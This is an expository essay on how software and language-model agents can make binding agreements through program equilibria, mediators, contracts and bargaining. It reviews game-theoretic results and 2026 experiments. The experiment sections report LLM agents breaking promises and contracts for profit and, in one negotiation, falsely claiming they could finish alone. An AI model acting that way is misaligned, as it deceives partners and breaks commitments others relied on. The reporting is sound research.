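Software agents could make binding agreements without a legal system to enforce them. Tennenholtz (2004) proposed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

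CliqueBot is safe but fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes it in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions defect against each other. Both players want to cooperate, but they have failed to coordinate on the same source code.

A more robust program looks at what the other program does rather than how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) discusses DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that the other program will cooperate.

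Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each needs proof of the other's cooperation first. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose we can prove, within a formal system, that if a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. Then, by Löb's theorem, the statement itself has a proof. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. We can carry out this reasoning within the system, so the limited-length version of the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

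Programs can also simulate each other. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates immediately and the rest copy it. If ε is 0.05, this takes 20 steps on average. A program that always defects would get 1.1 on average against this one, while it could get 2 by cooperating. With three players, each simulation would start almost two more on average, so the number of simulations could grow without end.

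### How much can commitments achieve?

Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind, which covers every finite two-player game. For each such game, there is a set of commitment devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself alone (1 in the prisoner's dilemma). The devices are voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without committing.

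A commitment device must respond to the other player's device, not to the action that device selects. Suppose two retailers each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The problem disappears if each advertisement specifies a price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

In the proof, each player's device contains a proposed lottery over outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two devices propose the same lottery, the players add their random numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remaining fraction to draw the outcome. Neither player can bias the draw, because the fraction is equally likely to take any value as long as the other player's number is random. If the proposed lotteries differ, both devices use their fallback actions, each of which holds the other player to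 its security level.

Suppose the prisoners agree on a lottery in which half the time both cooperate and half the time A defects while B cooperates. On average, A gets 2.5 and B gets 1. B has no reason to deviate, because A's device would then defect and B would get at most 1. But B also gets no more than it would from mutual defection, so the theorem shows that commitments can support cooperation without showing that the gains are shared fairly.

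Joint lotteries matter most when the players need to do different things. In another of Kalai and colleagues' games, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. A joint lottery that chooses one player to give way, with equal probability, gives each an average of 5. If the players randomise separately, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

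Devices that recognise each other can also convey information. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must meet where it is to dig it up. Each person lives at a different one of the three and knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. Without communication, they can find it at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose each can choose a stubborn or a flexible device. A stubborn device sends its owner home, while a flexible one sends its owner to the partner's home if the partner's device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it. They have no conflict of interest, so the devices solve a pure coordination problem.

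### Agreements that enforce themselves

The folk theorem takes its name from an older result about repeated games, which reaches the same set of payoffs without commitment devices. Suppose the prisoners play again after each round with probability δ. Each cooperates until someone defects, and from then on always defects. An agent that cooperates throughout can expect a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

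An agent that defects immediately gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which totals 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7.

The agents enforce the agreement themselves, without a court or mediator, by defecting against anyone who breaks it. The threat is credible because defecting is the best response to an agent that always defects. This works only if the agents expect to meet again and can see what the other did. They also must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, which would leave no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

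If partners change every round, reputation can replace repeated meetings. However, an agent that defected to punish an earlier defector should keep its good reputation. To tell punishment from exploitation, agents also need to know the histories of their partners' past partners.

Ray studies what agents agree to rather than how they enforce it, and is willing to call an agreement binding even if repeated play sustains it. The method of enforcement matters to a designer, though, because a contract or mediator, unlike repeated play, can work between strangers who meet only once.

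### Bargaining over the terms

Agents who can make an enforceable contract must still agree on its terms. In the Nash program, researchers look for those terms by modelling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. John Nash began the program in the 1950s with bargaining between two agents.

Suppose firms A and B from the earlier example are negotiating over the 90 they could save by merging. In each round, a coin toss decides who makes an offer. If the other firm rejects it, the talks collapse with probability 10% and neither firm saves anything. Otherwise they try again. By symmetry, each firm expects 45 from a new round, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The proposer offers exactly 40.5 and keeps 49.5. Since each firm is equally likely to be the proposer, it expects the average of 49.5 and 40.5, which is 45.

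As the risk of collapse shrinks, the proposer's advantage disappears and both offers approach an equal split. The equal split is also the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Nash first derived this solution from axioms, without describing any negotiation. If A makes two-thirds of the offers, A gets 60 on average by the same calculation, so the bargaining procedure affects the terms even when both firms are perfectly rational.

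Okada's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games* extends this approach to larger groups. Apart from a technical requirement, he finds that everyone can agree on the Nash solution exactly when no group would gain by leaving, assuming the agents left behind would then strike their own Nash bargain. With equal chances to propose, the three firms that save 120 by merging would receive 40 each. A and B could save 90 without C, which is more than their combined share of 80, so the condition fails. If the merger saved 150, each firm would receive 50 and no pair would gain by leaving.

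Like Perry and Reny's game, Okada's helps explain which terms agents would accept but takes it for granted that they will keep to them.

### Cooperation becomes possible but not certain

Tewolde and colleagues combine several of these results in one theorem. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another combination of actions that gives every player more than the equilibrium does. Players who have contracts or mediators can get these higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They can also do so through repeated play or a sufficiently detailed reputation system, if the game is likely enough to continue. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.

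The proof uses the same idea for every mechanism. Everyone plays the better combination, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. For contracts and mediators, the players first propose and vote on terms. They support only the terms that lead to the better outcome, and play the original equilibrium if those terms don't take effect.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can still reject every contract and defect, because if either expects the other to reject, its own vote makes no difference. This equilibrium seems fragile when only one contract is on offer, since an agent loses nothing by accepting and gains if the other accepts too. It is harder to dismiss when there are many contracts to choose from.

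Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property office that stocks many contracts, where a sale takes place only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Buyer and seller are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking. But once they agree on one, neither wants to sign a different one, so conversation can solve the problem. Talk cannot solve a problem of cooperation, but it often can once enforcement turns the problem into one of coordination.

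### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022; longer version, Haupt et al., 2024) was an early attempt to give this kind of contract to agents that learn by trial and error. In one of the paper's games, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. Under a contract, the other agents pay a cleaner for each piece of waste it removes.

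One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect if all accept. Christoffersen and colleagues state that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. This claim is stronger than the theorem in *CoopEval*, but it seems to need a further assumption. Under their rules all agents vote at once, so an agent that expects the others to reject has no reason to accept, and universal rejection should also be an equilibrium. Having the agents vote one after another would avoid this problem.

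The proposer can also keep the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other agent would get 1 without a contract, so the proposer could demand a payment of 1 for signing. The proposer would then end up with 3 of the total of 4, and the other agent would be no better off. Christoffersen and colleagues found that the total may fall short of the maximum when several agents can propose, though that arrangement might seem fairer.

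In their experiments, agents with contracts reached the best total in the prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, four and eight. Agents that could reward each other but could not commit to it in advance did much worse. In more complex games, the agents with contracts had to train in two stages, first practising under randomly chosen contracts and then learning which ones to propose and accept. They did at least as well in almost every case as agents trained together to maximise the total.

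The experiments assumed perfect enforcement. The software changed the agents' rewards as soon as they acted, so the agents could not break a contract. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand for each game.

### What enforcement requires

Outside such experiments, somebody must be able to observe whether an agent kept its word. Suppose a defection from the prisoners' contract is detected only with probability q. A defector then expects to pay qt rather than t, so cooperation is dominant only if t is greater than 1/q. If half of all defections go unnoticed, the payment must exceed 2 instead of 1. It must also be clear who defected. A dirty river shows that somebody failed to clean it, but nobody can charge the right agent without knowing whose turn it was.

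Software agents can keep logs of their actions, and sometimes they can show each other their code. But the code is useful evidence only if it is the code that will run. Full access is also rare, since a company may let others query its AI model without revealing how it works. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. If this distribution does not depend on what the other player submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game, and defecting is dominant again.

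An agreement's terms must also have a definite meaning in every case. Terms written in code are more precise than terms in ordinary language, but a program may never halt. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles this by assuming that all programs halt or that failure to halt counts as a default action, such as defecting. Precise terms can still fail to capture what the parties care about. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, agents who harvest too many apples slow the growth of new ones. The contract defines overharvesting as taking an apple with fewer than four others within a distance of five. An agent could follow this rule and still harm the orchard in a way the designers had not foreseen.

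Finally, the penalty must be large enough to deter defection and possible to collect. An agent with only 0.5 to lose will still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever fine the contract specifies. One solution is for each agent to deposit more than 1 before the game begins. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could hold the deposits and pay them out according to fixed rules. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) adds that smart contracts on Ethereum can inspect one another, much as the programs in Tennenholtz's game do. But a smart contract can only act on the information it receives, so if the agents' work takes place elsewhere, someone still has to report truthfully whether they did it.

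Mediators and conditional programs don't need deposits, because the penalty for defecting is that the other side defects too. But they do need to prevent an agent from taking back control after the other has committed. If A could withdraw after the mediator had already cooperated on B's behalf, A would get 3 and B would get nothing.

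## Do contracts and mediators work between language-model agents?

In theory, repetition, detailed reputation records, mediators and contracts make cooperation possible but not certain, so only experiments can show which outcome real agents reach. In two studies from 2026, language models negotiated their own agreements and then played under them. In both, contracts raised the agents' total payoff when the terms were precise and software carried them out.

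### Four dilemmas and six models

Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the common fund with three contributors. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. Newer models have come out since.

The incentive to defect is less obvious in the other two games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but a seller who names 4 against 5 gets 6, one who names 3 against 4 gets 5, and the incentive to undercut continues down to 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and a partner decides whether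 to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10, but a partner who keeps everything gets 20. The investor therefore does better by not investing, and both end up with 4.

Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. The prompt used code names for the actions and did not name the game, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified it as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in one transcript.

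To set up a contract or mediator, each agent designed a proposal, then the agents voted and only the winning proposal was offered. A contract set a payment for each action, to or from the other players, and took effect only if everyone signed. A mediator's plan set the action it would play for each possible number of delegating agents. Tewolde and colleagues used a vote because offering several similar proposals at once would have given the agents a severe coordination problem. The experiment therefore tests cooperation with much of the difficulty of choosing a common contract already removed.

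In the repeated games, the same partners had an 80% chance of playing together again after each round. In the reputation games, partners changed every round. The short record showed a partner's own past games, and the fuller record also showed the histories of the agents that partner had played with.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

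| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Common fund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Fuller reputation record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Short reputation record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

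Without any device, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned the least.

Contracts did best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediators comes from the common-fund game. Contracts and mediators are nearly equal in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beats both in the trust game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. This probably matters more in a three-player game, because a group of three is more likely than a pair to include an agent that doesn't delegate. If one agent doesn't, a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates will defect for the rest, whereas a well-designed contract gives each agent a reason to contribute whatever the others do.

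Reputation records helped least, and the fuller record, which the theorem relies on, helped less than the short one. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly.

Payoffs also differed between models, which the overall averages don't show. With contracts, the version of Gemini that doesn't reason first averaged 1.14, more than the payoff from full cooperation, because other agents made payments to it. Claude averaged 0.56. In the common fund, it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, though this result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues call Claude "overly nice" in some of these games.

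### What happens when users switch models

These averages assume that all six models are equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earn more. They used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory, which starts from equal shares and updates them in steps:

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff against the current mix)

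After each step, the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by about 10.5% per step, or almost 150-fold in 50 steps. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the effect depends on the device. Suppose a fraction x of agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. A cooperator gets 2x on average and a defector gets 1 + 2x, so defectors always earn 1 more and cooperators die out. Suppose instead that a fraction x delegate to a mediator, which cooperates only if both agents delegate, and the rest defect. A delegating agent then averages 1 + x and a defector gets 1, so delegating agents earn more whenever x is above 0, and their advantage grows with x.

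The results followed this pattern. Without a device, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts it rose to 1.00. Tewolde and colleagues could not do the calculation for reputation, because agents there keep changing partners and so there is no separate payoff for each pair of models.

The models that cooperated successfully with one another took over during these steps and the rest became rare, but no model learned anything. Under contracts in the common fund, for example, Qwen3-30B was the second-best earner in the initial mix and the second-worst in the final one. The calculation considers only these six models, so it cannot show what would happen if somebody trained a model to exploit contracts or mediators. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with specially built agents to future work.

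The gain from repeated play matters most to a designer because repeated play needs no outside enforcement. It worked about as well as a contract among agents that play repeated games well and expect to meet again.

### How good were the proposals?

A poorly designed agreement does not resolve the dilemma. If a mediator cooperates even when only one agent delegates to it, delegating is the same as cooperating unconditionally, and the other agent can defect and get a payoff of 3.

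Most proposals avoided such mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals by GPT-4o, by Qwen3-30B in the traveller's dilemma and by GPT-5.2 in the common fund.

The stricter test of a contract is whether it makes cooperating weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Proposed contracts passed this test 94% of the time in the common fund and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's contracts passed 83% of the time and the other models' only 50–67%.

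The size of the temptation may explain the difference. An agent gains 0.5 by keeping its contribution to the common fund, so a contract that adds 1 to the payoff from contributing is enough. In the trust game, the partner gains 10 by keeping everything, whereas the investor gains at most 4 by holding back. An agent that considered only the investor's side would propose far too small a payment.

In most games, at least one proposed contract or mediator won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time, and agents accepted the winning contract even more often. When GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, it mostly found self-interest and equilibrium play. If the stated reasons are accurate, the models cooperated because doing so under the agreement served their own interests.

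### Why contracts did worst in the stag hunt

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which the best outcome pays each agent 5. The devices came out in almost the reverse of their order in the four dilemmas:

| Device | Average payoff | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Short reputation record | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 |
| Fuller reputation record | 4.89 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
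| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Mediator | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 |
| Contract | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 |

The first four devices performed similarly, but contracts did clearly worse. They were the only device that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

Enforcement is not a safe default for coordination problems. Players in a stag hunt need confidence in each other rather than enforcement, and a record of past hunts can provide that confidence. With a contract, they must instead design and compare payments, agree to them, and add them to the original payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this may be too complicated for less capable models.

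### Paying for each other's steps

The games above last only one move after a contract takes effect. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a test in which agents must keep promises over several moves.

Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite corner. Those two corners are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. To move onto a square, an agent must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left; otherwise it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six steps and leaves ten chips, so the best possible total is 140 points, or 70 per agent.

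An agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's later steps, then refuse when the partner takes one. Without contracts, the agents broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. The other models were GPT-4.1, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout and Qwen-3-235B. In the main experiment, each model played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

Before moving, the agents could negotiate one of three contracts:

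- A coded trading contract lists the squares for which one agent will pay the other's way. A judge model turns the negotiated terms into structured data, and both agents must confirm them. Software then transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that cannot pay scores 0.
- A natural-language trading contract is the negotiation itself. At each move, the judge rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that step.
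- A points contract promises the other agent up to 20 points if the promising agent reaches its goal. Software deducts them at the end.

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which agents swap chips immediately, so no agent has to trust a promise. The table shows the joint reward in each version as a share of the best possible total.

| Contract | Promises to pay later | Chips swapped at once |
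|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Points | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Coded contracts added 0.12 when agents otherwise had to rely on promises, but only 0.03 when they could swap chips at once. We would expect this if these contracts help mainly by making promises reliable.

The improvement was also limited to three of the six models. With coded contracts, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, Qwen-3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90 and Qwen-3-30B from 0.52 to 0.82. The other three changed by no more than 0.02.

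Points contracts gave agents a stake in each other's success but did not enforce their promises to pay for steps. Their effect was modest in the case that mattered most, when one agent controlled the last squares before the goal. That agent broke its promises there 21% of the time, compared with 30% without a contract.

### Promise-breakers and promise-keepers

In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 played against two other models on boards where neither agent could finish alone. The table lists the average score of the agent that moved first, then that of the other agent.

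| Pair | No contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

When Qwen-3-30B moved first without a contract, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its steps, reached the goal and then stopped helping. Qwen kept only 6 of its 102 promises in those games. Both agents did much better with coded contracts.

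Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, so there was less for a contract to fix. The pair's total fell by 10 to 14 points with one. The test used only 20 boards, but the result suggests that a contract can lower the parties' total when they would mostly have kept their word anyway.

### Why natural-language contracts did harm

On the boards where each agent needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with a natural-language one. The natural-language trading contracts covered about as much as the coded ones, with agents using about 2.6 covered squares per game under both, or 1.3 each. But each agent needed two chips from the other, so most pairs still had to make further deals during the game.

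With natural-language contracts, agents proposed 1.4 of these deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 with coded contracts. When agents declined to trade, they cited their existing contract 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with coded ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too much on an agreement that was not enough to get them to the goal.

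The contract's format may have contributed to this. Agents with a coded contract had to confirm a list of squares, which makes a missing square easier to notice, while agents with a natural-language contract had only a long conversation full of rejected offers. The study doesn't test this explanation, because the two contracts also differ in how the judge applies them.

The judge might also have left agents stranded by wrongly refusing to cover some of their moves. Wyse and colleagues report only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, but that check would not reveal wrongful refusals.

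### Who gained on unequal boards

On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue could not. Coded contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. They moved the pair closer to an efficient outcome, but mostly gave Red, the stronger agent, no reason to sign.

When agents had no contract and had to rely on promises to pay later, no pair on these boards ended with both agents better off than they would have been alone. Adding coded contracts raised the share of games in which both gained to only 6%. When agents could swap chips immediately, both gained in 20% of games even without a contract. The possible gains from trade were large. Red loses 5 points for each chip it gives up, while Blue gains at least 20 points by reaching the goal. If Blue needs one chip, any payment between 5 and 20 points benefits both.

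Coded contracts, however, cannot transfer points, and agents often split the squares equally even when only one of them needed help. Points contracts suited these boards better in principle, but they left both agents better off only 10% of the time when agents relied on promises and 26% of the time when they could swap chips at once.

The terms also depended on what the agents knew. In points contracts between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red secured a net promise of 12.9 points when both could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could. In one negotiation on a board where both needed help, Blue falsely claimed that it could finish alone by a longer route. Red had the information to check this, but accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer.

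The CT-Bench prompt begins by telling each model that it is "a selfish agent", and Tewolde and colleagues also told their models to maximise their own points. These instructions help test whether an agreement can withstand self-interest, but they make the high rates of defection without an agreement a poor guide to how the same models would treat each other under ordinary instructions. Even when told to be selfish, the two Llama models often accepted trades that gained them nothing, so their high joint rewards partly reflect generosity.

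### When agents can break the contract

In both studies, software enforced the contracts automatically, so agents could not refuse to honour them. In the games run by Tewolde and colleagues, agents could also promise any payment without showing that they could afford it. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) instead simulates a financial system in which compensation uses up part of an agent's balance sheet.

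In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, during which prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The contract has no automatic enforcement, so nothing forces the supplier to deliver what it promised.

When conditions were predictable, the agents negotiated contracts that they could fulfil and that benefited both. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine model pairings negotiated mutually beneficial contracts. Unless prompted, the agents did not add clauses covering what would happen if something went wrong, although these could have improved the contracts.

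The agents also broke contracts for profit, in 16–90% of episodes with a cooperating partner. They still did so when the contracts were made easier to fulfil, so many of the breaches were deliberate. Direct instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, lowered the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less.

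## When do binding agreements still lead to poor outcomes?

The language models with catering contracts could break them for profit. If nobody could break an agreement and bargaining took no time, effort or money, many economists would expect an efficient outcome, because the parties could replace any wasteful outcome with a deal that made everyone better off.

The argument goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on the harm that one party's activity does to another. Suppose a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door 100 a year, and a filter would cost 60. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory installs the filter because that is cheaper than paying 100 in compensation. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry pays it between 60 and 100 to install the filter. The air ends up clean in both cases, and the law determines only who bears the cost.

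George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Economists still dispute its relevance, according to Medema (2020). Some would start any analysis of such harms from the theorem, while one critic would confine it to a "transactions costs-free fairyland". *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists five conditions for the theorem: property rights are perfect, contracts are perfectly enforceable, bargaining is free, everyone knows everyone's preferences, and the parties are rational.

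AI has revived interest in the theorem. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate terms and monitor compliance. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because its limit is computing power rather than a person's time. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a diesel lorry approaching the street of a child with asthma. The residents' agents ask for a fee, and the lorry's agent decides whether to pay it or take another road.

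Shahidi and colleagues do not claim that such markets are always efficient, and Krier treats the theorem as a benchmark. Easy bargaining meets only one of the five conditions, and agreements can turn out badly even when all five hold.

### When it pays to stay out

When a coalition's worth depends on how the outsiders organise themselves, economists replace the characteristic function with a partition function, which gives the coalition a separate worth for each partition of the outsiders.

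Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they sell a total quantity Q, the price is 1 − Q. Firms that form a cartel act as one seller, and separate sellers choose their quantities at the same time. With m sellers, each sells 1/(m + 1) at a price of 1/(m + 1), for a profit of 1/(m + 1)².

| Partition | Profit of each seller | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/4 | 1/12 |
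| Two together, one alone | 1/9 | 1/18 in the pair, 1/9 alone |
| All separate | 1/16 | 1/16 |

A firm should stay in the full cartel, where it earns 1/12. If it left, it would earn 1/9 only as long as the other two firms stayed together. They would do better by splitting up, because each would then earn 1/16 instead of 1/18, and the firm that left would also end up with 1/16.

The core depends on what a firm can expect if it leaves, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule sets this too low here. Under the rule, a single firm is worth zero because the other two could flood the market until the price reached zero. But that would wipe out their own profits, and the departing firm can count on 1/16.

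*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) generalises this way of looking ahead. In the model, all the agents start in one coalition. Any group may leave to form its own coalition, but it can't come back or join another. Agents in the same coalition can make binding agreements, while the coalitions respond to each other as separate players. To find the equilibria, Ray and Vohra start from the partition in which everyone is alone and work towards larger coalitions. At each stage, an agreement counts as an equilibrium only if no group would gain by leaving, given the stable partition that its departure would lead to.

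A full cartel of five firms fails this test. Each firm earns 1/20 in the cartel. If one leaves, the other four split into two pairs, because they earn 1/32 each that way and only 1/36 each by staying together. The pairs last, because a firm that left its partner would cause the other pair to split too, and all five firms would then earn 1/36 each. The first firm to leave therefore earns 1/16 instead of 1/20, so it leaves, and total profit falls from 1/4 to 3/16. Ray and Vohra find that the full cartel survives with two, three, four or nine firms but not with five to eight. Customers benefit when the cartel collapses, so the outcome is inefficient only for the firms.

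Ray and Vohra's other main case is a public good. Suppose three towns each have 1 unit of money and can build a shared flood barrier. A barrier that costs y is worth √y to each town, whether or not that town paid. Towns that cooperate choose the barrier that is best for them jointly.

| Towns cooperating | Spent on the barrier | Payoff of a town that pays | Payoff of a town that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
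| Three | 2.25 | 1.75 | – |
| Two | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| None | 0.25, by one town | 1.25 | 1.5 |

If one town leaves, it gets 2 instead of 1.75. The other two stay together, because neither can get more than 1.5 by splitting up. To keep all three together, an agreement would have to give each town at least 2, or 6 in total, but together they have only 5.25. So two towns build a smaller barrier and the third pays nothing. The total payoff is 5 instead of 5.25, even though every town has complete information and can sign any contract.

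All three towns would now be better off if they negotiated again, built the larger barrier and divided the 5.25 so that the outsider got 2.1 and the others 1.575 each. Ray and Vohra's model rules this out because coalitions in it can split but never merge, which they acknowledge is a serious omission. They also point out that a new deal would not settle the matter, because either of the two towns with 1.575 could then leave in the hope of getting 2.

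With four towns, the full agreement holds because no town gains by leaving. If one left, another would follow, and the remaining two would build the barrier. The first to leave would still get 2. In this example, full agreement is possible only when the number of towns is a power of two.

Two agents don't have this problem, because neither can benefit from an agreement it hasn't joined. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model of negotiation. In their model, outcomes are always efficient with two players, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, some situations have only inefficient equilibria. Too little of a public good gets built because some players choose to stay out of the negotiations.

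Faster negotiation doesn't help, because the third town has no trouble finding or understanding the deal. Krier expects agents representing 10,000 residents to form a coalition against a polluter almost instantly. This could work if the polluter has to pay the residents. If the residents have to pay the polluter, each would rather let the others pay and still get the cleaner air.

Binding software could also help if the towns' programs committed in advance never to form a pair. A town that left would then get at most 1.5, so all three would stay. But a town could use the same technology to commit first to staying out, and the other two would then do best to build without that town. Cheap agents can also create new externalities. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, job seekers' agents send so many tailored applications that employers struggle to find the right candidate.

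### Promises made to gain an advantage

Even two agents can misuse binding promises if each can make them without the other's consent. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study a game in which A and B can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. The payoffs to A and B are:

| | B contributes | B does not |
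|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Coase's reasoning suggests that each agent should promise to pay the other for contributing. If both promise 2.5, contributing is better for each agent whatever the other does. Both then contribute, the payments cancel out, and each gets 2.

But A can do better by changing its promise. It offers B only 1.1 for contributing, and also promises to return any payment that B makes to A for contributing. A now has no reason to contribute. B expects this but still contributes, because contributing alone gives it −1 + 1.1 = 0.1, while not contributing gives it 0. A gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

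A can do this whatever B has promised, because A can always commit to returning B's payments. B can do the same to A. Each can therefore secure almost 3, but their combined payoff never exceeds 4, so no pair of promises that leads both to contribute is stable.

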